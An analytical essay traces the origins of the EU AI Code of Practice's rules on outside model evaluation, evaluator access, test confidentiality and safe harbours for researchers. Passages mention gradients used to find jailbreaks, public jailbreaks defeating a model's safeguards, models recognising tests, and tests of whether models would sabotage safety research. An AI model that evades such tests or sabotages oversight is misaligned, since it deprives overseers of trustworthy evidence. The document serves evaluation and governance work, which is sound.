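Soder and Oueslati (2025) described mandatory outside assessment as arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting process in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement for the think tank Interface. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that industry bodies were still calling the external risk assessments "burdensome" after the third draft.

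The companies' main argument was that a code requiring outside testing would exceed the Act it is supposed to implement. This argument depended on one phrase in the preamble. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, takes this to mean that providers may choose either.

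The paper also argues that a mandate would use up scarce safety staff for an uncertain benefit, because few experts can assess these risks at the level of the model and nobody has settled how to tell whether an outside test is valid. It proposes that the code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when three conditions all hold: the model adds risk, the company lacks the expertise to assess it, and a qualified assessor is available. The first two conditions closely follow the second draft, but in that draft either one alone triggered the duty.

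The drafters had answered the legal argument in the second draft, where they said it was in line with their interpretation of Recital 114 to specify when outside assessment was appropriate and when it was unnecessary. The recital's wording fits both this interpretation and the opposing one. A recital helps to interpret a law but creates no duty, and Article 55 requires evaluation without specifying who must do it. The code is therefore stricter than the Act's explicit text, but a company that objects does not have to sign it.

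Providers also feared that outside assessment would become a licence they needed to release a model. The drafters pointed out that companies could disagree with an assessor's conclusions and that the results would go to the AI Office only at release. The third draft's concessions on the shortage of evaluators included a grace period until November 2025 and permission to turn away any evaluator who would not protect trade secrets. The final appendix keeps the protection for secrets but has no grace period.

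Soder and Oueslati wanted a stricter rule. They argued that testers have a lot of discretion over how they test these models, and that a company using only its own testers is in effect judging its own work. They also argued that an independent assessment would most help small European firms that build products on someone else's model, because these firms have too little bargaining power to demand proof that the model is safe. In their view, the cost would be small next to the millions or billions that large companies spend on training, and a mandate would give new evaluators a reason to enter the market, which would reduce the shortage that industry complained about.

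Their weakest argument is that EU law requires outside assessment in all safety-critical industries. Manufacturers of many kinds of machinery may assess their own products, and so may providers of many high-risk systems under the AI Act. They also cite the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. That comparison supports mandatory outside assessment as policy, but it gives little support to their reading of Recital 114, because lawmakers wrote the audit requirement into the statute.

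The third draft moved towards their position. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought this draft was much weaker overall than the first but was pleased that companies would find it harder to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Its director, Gaia Marcus, also said that the code largely drew on companies' existing practices and voluntary international commitments.

One later change may have come directly from this debate. The third draft suggested a public call for assessors lasting at least two weeks. On 20 March 2025, ten days before comments closed, Soder and Oueslati proposed exempting only companies that had spent four weeks looking for assessors. The final text suggests a call lasting 20 business days, or four working weeks. The timing fits, and they could have submitted the proposal through the consultation. But the drafters also give 20 business days as a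 suitable period for most evaluations, so they may simply have preferred that figure.

After the final text came out, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, asked that future versions of the code give more detailed guidance on external evaluations.

### The Commission's own power to test

The AI Office can test a model without relying on the code of practice. Article 92 of the Act lets it do so when the information a provider has supplied isn't enough to judge compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

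Under Appendix 3.5 of the code, the company picks the evaluator and considers the results before it releases the model. Article 92 instead lets the regulator decide to investigate, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine. It does not set up routine testing before every release.

Article 92 may also help explain why participants disliked seeing the AI Office among the possible evaluators. The Office could have ended up investigating a model it had helped to assess before release. The UK institute does not have this conflict of interest, because it has no power to enforce the Act. The drafters had a reason to remove the AI Office that didn't apply to foreign institutes, which makes it more likely that they removed "government bodies" as a side effect.

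### The voluntary model

The UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* on 27 October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit. The paper suggested that companies let independent evaluators test their models throughout development and use, especially before release. The government presented the paper as a collection of promising practices for companies to consider, not as mandatory policy.

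The Bletchley Declaration, issued at the summit, said that developers of the most advanced AI had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. In a separate statement on safety testing, the chair recorded that governments had a role in testing new models before and after release for critical risks, including those to national security. The listed participants included the EU, the UK, the US and several leading AI companies, so the EU had joined a plan for government testing a year before drafting of the code began.

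In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to consider results from outside evaluations "as appropriate". The possible evaluators they named were independent third parties, their home governments and other bodies those governments considered suitable.

The US institute turned these general promises into agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it announced on 29 August 2024. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to work closely with its UK counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The first public results were the two joint tests that the institutes published later that year.

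All of these arrangements depended on the companies' consent. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet given the UK institute access to their models before release, despite the promises made at Bletchley. The code's drafters could have learned from this that goodwill was not enough, but they would have learned the same from industry's resistance to a mandate.

The final rule requires signatories to seek outside evaluation and allows any qualified evaluator to do it. Under the institutes' voluntary arrangements, a government did the testing and the company could refuse.

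The second draft was much closer to the voluntary model. It combined government testing, special treatment for national security and the sharing of results between countries, all of which were part of the institutes' work by then. On 20 November 2024, a month before that draft, the US institute had announced a taskforce of American government agencies to test models for national security risks. The similarity between the draft and the institutes' work is good evidence that the drafters had the institutes in mind when they wrote about "government bodies" and "international government bodies", since few other public bodies were testing these models.

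The second draft's wording could plausibly have come from the Seoul commitments instead. They also put independent evaluators and governments side by side, and the drafters had listed them among the inputs to the first draft. The chair's statement from Bletchley had already linked testing by governments to national security. But neither document explains mutual recognition as well as the institutes' joint tests do. Most likely, the drafters were making room for something the institutes already did. The institutes therefore probably influenced the second draft, but this explains almost nothing in the final rule because the wording was gone by March 2025.

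### Academic proposals

Researchers had proposed requiring outside scrutiny of AI before either institute existed. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and colleagues drew on experience in other industries to argue for a system of independent AI audits. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and co-authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies included independent scrutiny by external experts among the safety standards they proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

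In November 2023, Anderljung and nine colleagues published a more detailed proposal called ASPIRE, which stands for six things that outside scrutiny needs: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. A searching attitude means looking for problems that nobody has told the evaluators to look for. Anderljung later became a vice-chair of the working group on governance, whose part of the code covered outside assessment in all three drafts.

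The code's second draft makes most of the same points. It requires assessors to have expertise and independence, requires companies to give them access and resources, and limits the duty to cases where the risk justifies it. These are obvious conditions for a good audit, so the overlap is only moderate evidence of borrowing. The link to a particular drafter is much stronger evidence, because that person had written about this exact subject and was connected to the group responsible for the rule.

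Lisa Soder, who argued for the mandate in March 2025, was one of Anderljung's co-authors on ASPIRE. ASPIRE made their shared ideas public well before Anderljung and the other drafters began work on the code. This academic work and Recital 114 explain the basic duty to use outside evaluators better than the institutes' practice does.

### What signatories have reported

The leading signatories have continued to use the institutes. OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5 says CAISI and the UK institute had early access to the model and tested its safeguards and its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic's September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also names both institutes as testers before release, and the UK institute contributed to Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions). When Google released Gemini 3 in November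 2025, it said it had given the UK institute early access. The UK institute was still testing signatories' models in 2026, when it reported on GPT-5.5.

In these 2025 publications, the companies describe the institutes' work as cooperation with governments or external experts and don't present it as their way of meeting Appendix 3.5. The publications don't show what the companies have told the AI Office in their full Model Reports, where signatories must explain their choice of evaluator. A company could rely on the UK institute there without saying so in the published version.

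The UK institute would probably qualify as an evaluator. It has the expertise, it doesn't depend on the companies for its existence, and it is used to handling secrets. The American institute formally meets the same conditions, but since its mission changed in 2025 it may not want to help companies comply with European rules.

Neither institute could easily satisfy the whole duty. The tests that OpenAI describes for GPT-5 would help with two of the code's four specified risks, cyber offence and weapons, but they don't cover radiological or nuclear weapons, or harmful manipulation. A signatory would have to find other evaluators for the remaining risks, unless its model was similarly safe to an older one for those risks. The institutes also choose their own work, so a signatory that relied on one would need a replacement if the institute declined or couldn't finish before the planned release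 date.

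## The access, time and protection evaluators must be given

An evaluator who can only type questions into a chatbot for two days will learn much less than one who can study the model's inner workings for a month. Appendix 3.4 of the final code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, therefore lists what a company must give the people who test its model, both its own testers and outsiders. Appendix 3.5 adds a rule to keep outsiders' tests confidential. Measure 3.5, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, gives researchers access after release.

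### What a testing team receives

Most people have black-box access to a model, meaning they send it text and read the reply. Appendix 3.4 also mentions activations, gradients and logits, all signals from inside the model. Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, and researchers can sometimes find signs in them that the model has recognised a test. Gradients show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output, so testers can use them to search for jailbreaks much faster than by trial and error. Logits are the scores a model gives each possible next piece of text.

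Suppose a model can only refuse or agree when asked for a dangerous recipe, and its logit for refusing is 5.3 higher than its logit for agreeing. It is then about 200 times (e^5.3) as likely to refuse, so it agrees roughly once in 200 attempts. A tester who sees only the replies has only a 39% chance of seeing it agree at least once in 100 attempts, so may well conclude that it always refuses. A tester with the logits can calculate the true rate from a single attempt. The numbers are invented, but the difference matters because a released model may receive the same request thousands of times.

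The appendix also mentions chains of thought, the written reasoning many models produce before they answer, and the model version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only version. Testers should receive background information, including the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), relevant training data and earlier evaluation results. They also need enough computing power, engineering help and time. The code gives 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods.

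The words "as appropriate" qualify much of this list. A company could reasonably decide that a multiple-choice biology test does not require access to gradients. It must also consider whether deeper access would make the model easier to steal, and may have to run background checks on contractors who could access unreleased weights.

### Keeping the tests confidential

Under Appendix 3.5, a company must not undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. Suppose an evaluator has 200 secret questions about making pathogens. If the company keeps them and trains its next model to refuse those 200, the model will look safe on the test but may still answer similar questions that weren't on it. Stored questions can also reveal what a government considers dangerous, or how it tests for it.

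The rule can make misuse harder to catch, because companies often keep logs for that purpose. If someone stole an evaluator's login for a helpful-only model, a company without logs might not notice. The code partly addresses this by requiring evaluators to have their own information security, and an evaluator can agree to some logging.

### How the provisions developed

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained only a general promise of "enough time, model access, and compute budget". The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added that companies would work towards giving more evaluators grey-box and white-box access (partial and full access to a model's internals). For outside evaluators testing before release, it also required "non-retention of experiments", the ability to report results independently, and guarantees against retaliation.

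The European Commission's third draft was much more detailed. It listed access to logits, fine-tuning, chains of thought and a model version without safeguards, and introduced the figure of 20 business days. But it also told companies to give "the lowest level of access sufficient" for rigorous work. The drafters removed that instruction and the grey-box and white-box labels before July. They also named gradients for the first time.

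Outside evaluators lost some protection during drafting. The third draft included a requirement for companies to provide "secure inference", a way of running the model that protects the evaluator's data, where appropriate. The final text omits this requirement. The promises about independent reporting and retaliation now apply only after release, so a company that hires an evaluator under Appendix 3.5 can insist on a contract that forbids publication.

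### What the UK institute had learned

In October 2024, shortly before the code's first draft, UK AISI described its first year of testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute said it was not offering robust recommendations, but that in its experience evaluators needed a helpful-only model alongside the version meant for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model. They also needed regular technical discussions with the company's own testers, who could tell them about planned safeguards and share internal results.

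The institute was piloting three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result in one tier would lead to the next.

| Tier | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2 | Work tailored to the model, new attacks and some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| 3 | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with human uplift studies | Several weeks |

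The first two tiers would together take two to four weeks, and the code's 20 business days equal four weeks. The tiers were published five months before the third draft, so the drafters could have derived their figure from them. But the institute didn't recommend a single figure, and four weeks is a natural round number to choose. A human uplift study might not fit into four weeks, which is one reason the code makes the time depend on the method.

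To work faster, the institute wrote and approved its methods and draft reports before it received a model. It was also considering testing mostly on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the one the company would release, but it said that how to define similarity was an open question. The third draft of the code partly addressed this by making the right amount of testing time depend in part on how closely the tested model matched the final one and how stable it was. A model was stable if successive versions no longer differed significantly on general benchmarks and its core functions had stopped changing. The drafters may have had the institute's question in mind, although anyone who tests models before release faces the same problem. They dropped this passage from the final text.

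The closest match is on confidentiality, where the institute and the code's drafters both used the word "integrity" to justify the same safeguard. The institute wrote that evaluators must be able to "protect the integrity of their evaluations", for example through "non-logging guarantees". Two months later, the second draft of the code required non-retention. The third draft required companies not to "undermine the integrity of external assessments" by storing and analysing test data, and the final text keeps nearly the same wording.

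The order of the second draft's list also suggests the institute's influence. The draft lists model access, information about the model, time, resources and non-retention as things outside evaluators need. Apart from resources, the institute's paper covers the same subjects in the same order. The first draft put time before access and didn't mention non-retention.

The ban may have had other sources, since some AI companies already offered business customers a service that did not retain their data, and anyone with secret test questions would want similar protection. But the institute's paper better explains the shared wording and order. The drafters don't cite the paper, and no known meeting or comment connects it to this rule, so the evidence doesn't prove that they drew on it. Even so, it is somewhat more likely that they did than that they developed the rule independently, which is not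 true of most of the code's evaluation rules.

The paper also strengthens the case for British influence on two other rules. The institute said it tried to simulate relevant actors realistically, and would use more specialised elicitation if the likely attackers were motivated and well resourced. This resembles the second draft's rule on matching attackers about as closely as Anthropic's policy from the same month does. The institute also mentioned "question-answer sets" and "task-based evaluations" together, and the third draft added "task-based evaluations" directly after question sets in its list of methods. Both terms are common, so this is only a hint that the drafters had read the paper.

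### The joint tests

The British and American institutes had a chance to apply these lessons when they tested two models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that both institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that METR assessed it separately. The institutes compared methods and findings, but each ran its own tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes these tests as "separate but complementary".

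US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that they had "a limited period of access" to Claude before Anthropic released the model on 22 October. They first tried the evaluations on practice tasks and fixed any prompts or settings that limited the model's performance. They then ran the full tests and checked the results for remaining bugs.

Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. The testers sent it a description of the task and the available tools, the model proposed an action, and their software carried out the action in an isolated virtual computer, returned the result and repeated the cycle. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and, for hacking tasks, a program for reverse-engineering software. This method needs only ordinary text access, so the institutes could run it without the activations and gradients that the EU code later mentioned.

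The American institute tested Claude's biological abilities on part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testing it only without tools would have understated its abilities. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

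Both institutes also tested Claude's safeguards, and the US institute found that publicly known jailbreaks usually defeated them. The institutes warned that none of their results showed whether the model was safe to release. They had tested a narrow set of abilities in a pre-release version and spent far less than it would cost to have people do the same tasks, so users who spent more might get better results. They expected users to find further ways to improve the model's performance and get around its safeguards. Firmer conclusions would require more time, resources and agent designs, as well as monitoring after release.

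The second report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), covers OpenAI's o1. The version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so they adapted their agents to help it recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tool use might do better on many of the tests. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. Because there were only 40 challenges, o1's score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so it could have done noticeably better or worse on a different set.

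The institutes published the Claude results on 19 November 2024, five days after the first draft of the code. The o1 results followed on 18 December, the day before the second draft. Drafters could have read the Claude report while they worked on the second draft, and both reports before the third. But the first draft had already required enough time, access and computing power, and the UK institute had explained in October why evaluators needed them. The joint tests gave the drafters more evidence for these requirements but were probably not their source.

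### Academic work on access

The UK institute did not ask for activations, gradients or logits in its October paper, though academic researchers had been asking for deeper access for at least a year. In October 2023, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager studied what access outside researchers needed for work on advanced models. They recommended structured access, in which a company lets researchers do more than ordinary users can but keeps control of the model. A company could provide this through a research API, a software connection that gives approved researchers extra functions without letting them download the weights.

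Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, posted in January 2024, that auditors who see only a model's replies are limited to weaker attacks and can learn less about why the model behaves as it does. They called for white-box access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the findings of internal evaluations. Companies worried about theft could combine this access with technical, physical and legal safeguards.

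Appendix 3.4 covers much of the same material as the paper. It mentions activations and gradients together, as the paper does, and provides for access to training data and past results. The term "white-box" is weaker evidence of influence, because software testers have used it for decades.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a July 2024 paper led by Bucknall and Anka Reuel, discusses access for outside evaluators. Reuel later became one of the code's vice-chairs. Casper was a co-author, as were Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who also went on to lead work on the code. Several of the drafters had therefore worked with leading researchers on evaluator access only months before they began the code.

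| Final code | First draft to include it | UK institute in October 2024 | Closest other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and gradients | Second, through grey-box and white-box access | Did not ask for them | Academic work on access |
| Logits | Second | Did not ask for them | Academic work on access |
| Helpful-only version | Second | Asked for it | Anthropic's tests without safety training |
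| Chains of thought | Third | Did not ask for them | No clear source |
| Training data | Third | Did not ask for it | Academic work on access |
| Past evaluation results | Third | Asked for them | Academic work on access |
| Enough time | First, with 20 business days from the third | Asked for it, without a fixed period | No clear source for the figure |
| No storing of test data | Second | Asked for non-logging guarantees | Business services that keep no data |

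The rules on access probably have more than one source. The academic papers are a better explanation than the institute's work for the rules on internal signals and training data, but the institute's paper is the best explanation for the ban on storing test data.

The idea of giving evaluators a helpful-only version of a model could have come from either an institute or a company. The term comes from Anthropic's research, and Anthropic's October 2024 policy already required tests on models without safety training. Google DeepMind had also let some outside testers turn down its safety filters. The UK institute's request shows that governments wanted this access too, but it is too similar to what companies were already doing to show where the drafters got the idea.

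Access to chains of thought was a newer problem. OpenAI began hiding the full reasoning of its o1 models from users in September 2024, six months before the drafters first mentioned such access. After the code came out, companies still differed in the access they gave. When the UK institute tested whether several models would sabotage safety research, it could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5.

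### Access after release

Measure 3.5 requires companies to monitor a model for risks once it is on the market. As part of this, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. Companies may provide access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, or they may publish the weights. They are exempt for any risk on which the model is about as safe as an older model that has already been accepted.

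The company chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria, which can be stricter for a helpful-only model. It must not train its models on the test data without permission. After release, it may store and analyse the evaluators' results to assess and reduce systemic risk, which it may not do before release. The third draft had banned storage both before and after release.

The company also promises not to retaliate against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. Retaliation could be legal, such as a lawsuit, or technical, such as closing a researcher's account. Evaluators keep this protection if they meet five conditions:

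- They must not intentionally disrupt the service unless the company allows it.
- They must not intentionally misuse confidential user data.
- They must not intentionally use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public.
- They must not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure can't let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. A longer delay could be necessary, for example, for a jailbreak that would materially increase the risk if criminals learned of it before the company fixed it.

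The drafters changed this notice period twice. The second draft suggested 60 days, the third set a maximum of 30 days, and the final version uses 30 business days, or about 42 calendar days.

The principle dates from the first draft, which mentioned "assurances of non-retaliation against legitimate research activity" and asked when research safe harbours would be appropriate. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. Few participants objected to the idea, according to the drafters' notes in the second draft, which proposed a safe harbour for outside evaluators. Participants did object to that draft's call for "non-restrictive access". The drafters replied in the third draft that API access was enough, but added free credits for non-commercial research.

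### The researchers' proposal and the institutes' confidentiality

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms of use discouraged independent safety research, because researchers who tested a model for dangerous behaviour could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. They proposed that companies offer a "legal and technical safe harbor". The legal part would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed responsible disclosure rules, and the technical part would protect their accounts.

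The third draft of the code told companies to contribute to a "legal and technical safe harbour regime". Apart from the British spelling, the key phrase matches the paper's, and legal and technical protection are rarely paired, which points to the paper as the source. The final text drops the term "safe harbour" but keeps the pair in its promise of no "legal or technical retaliation". Rishi Bommasani, one of the code's vice-chairs, co-wrote the paper. The wording, the timing and Bommasani's involvement in both documents all fit, so the researchers' proposal is very probably the main source of this part of Measure 3.5.

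Some details have older origins. Security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software have long worked under similar conditions, including rules against disrupting services or demanding money. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, normally publishes them after 45 days, close to the code's six weeks. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 was also a precedent for researcher access, since it lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms.

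The institutes worked very differently. They tested models under agreements with the companies and shared their initial findings on Claude with Anthropic before the model's release. The UK institute's decision to withhold its biology results was consistent with its earlier statement that it could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* said that in two years of testing it had mainly shared results within government and with AI companies.

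This secrecy lets a government test for dangers that it would be reckless to describe in public, and companies may share more if they know that their secrets are safe. But it doesn't help a university researcher who finds a flaw and wants to publish it. The researcher and a state institute also face different threats, since a company is more likely to refuse the institute access to its next model than to sue it.

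Measure 3.5 has a precedent in the US institute's July 2024 draft guidance on misuse, where the institute recommended that developers provide safe harbours for outside safety research. The draft came out early enough for the code's drafters to have used it. But Longpre and colleagues had published their own safe harbour proposal four months earlier, with the wording that later appeared in the code, so the US guidance is at most a secondary source.

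## The people and meetings that link the code to the institutes

Two of the nine people who led the drafting of the safety chapter had helped set up the UK institute. A third, Yoshua Bengio, sat on its advisory board, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. None of the nine official biographies mentions work for the US institute.

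### Who drafted which rules

IEU Monitoring (2024), a news site, reproduces the Commission's 30 September 2024 announcement of the drafters, with a short biography of each. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, and also aimed for a balance of countries and genders. The drafts followed the groups' division of work.

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs | Related rules in its part of the drafts |
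|---|---|---|---|
| 2, risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl | Kinds of test, timing, elicitation, scientific rigour |
| 3, technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar | Safeguards and security |
| 4, governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel | Outside assessment and protection for outside evaluators |

The final chapter credits all three groups together, as the Future of Life Institute's copy shows, so it doesn't show who wrote Appendix 3.3 on testing safeguards. That appendix became a separate rule only in the final version, and it could have come from either of the first two groups in the table.

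### The drafters who had worked for the British government

Zacherl's link to the institute matters most, because it concerns testing. When the institute was starting up, Zacherl helped build its technical research team and its team for evaluating autonomous systems, meaning AI that acts with little supervision. Before that, Zacherl worked at DeepMind on simulated environments in which several AI agents learn together. The Commission's announcement gives no dates for these jobs, but the institute opened in November 2023, and by September 2024 the Commission was describing Zacherl as an independent systems designer. Within about a year, therefore, Zacherl went from helping build a government's evaluation team to helping lead the group that wrote the EU's evaluation rules. The European Commission's third draft still lists Zacherl as a vice-chair.

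Rajkumar had a bigger part in creating the institute but worked on policy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* describes him as a senior adviser to the British technology secretary who co-founded the institute and co-created the 2023 summit. According to AISI, he was the department's only AI researcher in June 2023, when Ian Hogarth became chair of the unit that later became the institute. Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported his departure on 5 August 2024, after two years in government and eight weeks before the Commission announced the drafters.

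Rajkumar could have told the other drafters what the institute was trying to do and how companies had responded. But Rajkumar left at least five months before the institute published its principles for evaluating safeguards, the British document most relevant to Working Group 3. Anything Rajkumar knew about that work from inside the government would have been about an early version.

Anderljung also has a connection to the British government, though not to the institute. GovAI's *Markus Anderljung* mentions a secondment to the Cabinet Office to advise on the UK's approach to regulating AI. The institute joined the Cabinet Office only in 2026, so the overlap is a coincidence.

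The remaining biographies mostly list university positions. Samwald taught at the Medical University of Vienna, Ziosi was a researcher at Oxford, and Schaake and Reuel were at Stanford. Schaake had also been a member of the European Parliament for ten years.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and Privitera was its lead writer. They worked on it with the UK institute, which provided the secretariat. Hogarth (2024) announced the principles behind the report in *Third progress report* on 5 February 2024. The interim edition followed in May 2024 and the full one in January 2025. Bengio and Privitera were therefore preparing the full report and the code's first two drafts at the same time, and would have been in regular contact with the institute's staff.

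This contact was probably a better way to pass on general knowledge about AI risk than to pass on the institute's own testing methods, because the institute's staff only organised the work. The report's scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, worked with Bengio and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sören Mindermann*. Bengio and Privitera would also have had to pass any lesson about testing to colleagues in another group, because their own working group dealt with mitigation.

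European experts also advised on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The report describes an advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Nuria Oliver, who co-chaired the code's working group on transparency and copyright, was a member. An idea that appears in both the report and the code could have come from any of these people.

### Meetings between governments

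The AI Office had formal contact with both institutes before and during the drafting.

| Date | Contact | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 April 2024 | US–EU ministerial meeting | Plan for a dialogue between the US institute and the AI Office |
| 11 July 2024 | First meeting of that dialogue | Watermarking, government computing, weather modelling |
| 4 November 2024 | UK–EU committee on regulation | General approaches to new technologies |
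| 20–21 November 2024 | First meeting of the Network | Risk assessment, testing, AI-generated content |
| February 2025 | Network exercise in Paris | Second joint test |
| 17 July 2025 | Network meeting in Vancouver | Results of the third joint test |

The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) promised that a dialogue between the US institute and the EU's AI Office would include an exchange of scientific information on "benchmarks, potential risks, and future technological trends". It also linked the dialogue to an existing US–EU plan on tools for evaluating and measuring AI. If the two bodies had discussed how to evaluate advanced models that summer, the AI Office might have told the code's drafters about it a few months later.

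When the directors of the US AI Safety Institute and the European AI Office met in July, they concentrated on labelling AI-generated content, government computing facilities and the use of AI to model the weather, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024). They also discussed "best practices" and "key risks" in general terms. The meeting shows that officials knew each other, but it is poor evidence that the Americans passed on anything about elicitation or access for evaluators.

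The British and European governments met ten days before the code's first draft. The UK government's *Fourth UK-EU Trade Specialised Committee on Regulatory Cooperation, Minutes* (2024) mentions AI only as one of the technologies a new British office would work on. The two sides agreed that technical exchanges on new technologies might be useful, which suggests that this committee, at least, had not yet arranged any. The committee dealt with regulation in general, so the AI Office and the UK institute could easily have held discussions elsewhere.

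*EU-UK digital cooperation* (Niestadt, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, reports that the EU and the UK have worked on shared approaches to measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The note gives no date for this work and doesn't mention the code as a result of it.

### The Network's statement on risk assessment

The most relevant meeting was the Network's first, in San Francisco. On 20 November 2024, six days after the code's first draft, the members endorsed a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, a subject the code also covered. According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), the AI Office coordinated the statement "with the UK". The AI Office was also organising the code, and the UK government ran the UK institute.

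The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) recommends that risk assessments be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. An actionable assessment leads to a decision. For example, a developer might decide in advance how much risk it will tolerate and which safeguards it will add if a test shows more risk than that. An iterative assessment is repeated during development and after release, and outside evaluators can repeat a reproducible one to check the result.

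The Network's statement came too late to explain most of the matching rules in the code. The first draft already linked safeguards to levels of risk, required tests at milestones and listed a range of methods. Reproducibility is the best candidate for influence, because the drafters added a definition of it in the second draft, a month after the Network's meeting. However, the definition's wording and grouping suggest that it came from academic sources, and the Network's statement contains nothing similar.

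The AI Office's role also makes the direction of any influence uncertain. Its staff had seen the code's first draft when they were finishing the statement, and may have used ideas from it. The statement is so general that the members could agree to it without changing what they did, and they explicitly kept the freedom to adapt their own assessments.

The joint tests offered a more practical way to learn from the institutes. In San Francisco, Network members discussed a prototype exercise and how to make their tests complement each other. They ran another exercise in Paris before the code's third draft. The AI Office took a larger part in the third exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests on AI agents. But the Network published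 those results a week after the final code, so the drafters could have used them only if someone had shared them privately.

During the drafting, the AI Office had little testing experience of its own, so the outside drafters probably supplied much of the technical knowledge. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the Office's post of head of AI safety was vacant from the start until December 2025. The first person to join its AI safety unit, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and RAND, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Office was thus recruiting from the same kinds of organisations as the drafters came from.

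### The Oxford Martin paper

Ziosi, a vice-chair of the group that wrote the evaluation rules, co-wrote a paper on cooperation between the AI Office and the UK institute while the drafting was under way. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) came out on 12 March, the day after the third draft. It notes that the work began before Ziosi joined the drafting and was "entirely unrelated" to the drafting.

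The paper describes two institutions with similar interests but very different experience. The UK institute had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had not yet carried out any technical evaluations. The paper names the International AI Safety Report and the Network as examples of projects to which both had contributed. It describes how the AI Office organised the drafting of the code but doesn't mention any British contribution. If the UK institute had formally helped to write the code, a paper on this subject would have been a natural place to report it. But Ziosi may have had to keep some discussions confidential, so the omission is only modest evidence against such help.

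Most of the paper is about what the two bodies could do in future. The authors suggest starting with a memorandum of understanding on evaluations, and running joint tests once the AI Office has its technical unit in place. They also propose that the UK institute might lead on new evaluation methods and on testing the most advanced abilities, while the AI Office standardised evaluations and built them into regulation. That is close to the kind of transfer that might explain the code's evaluation rules, but the authors were still recommending it in March 2025, when the drafters had already written most of those rules.

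One of their proposals, that the two bodies "mutually recognise evaluation results", resembles a passage in the code's second draft, where the drafters mentioned mutual recognition between government bodies. The joint British and American tests remain a plausible inspiration for that passage. Ziosi's involvement in the paper adds another possibility, that the idea came from academic work on how the institutes should cooperate. The paper appeared three months after the second draft, so it could reflect the source of the idea only if the authors had discussed it earlier.

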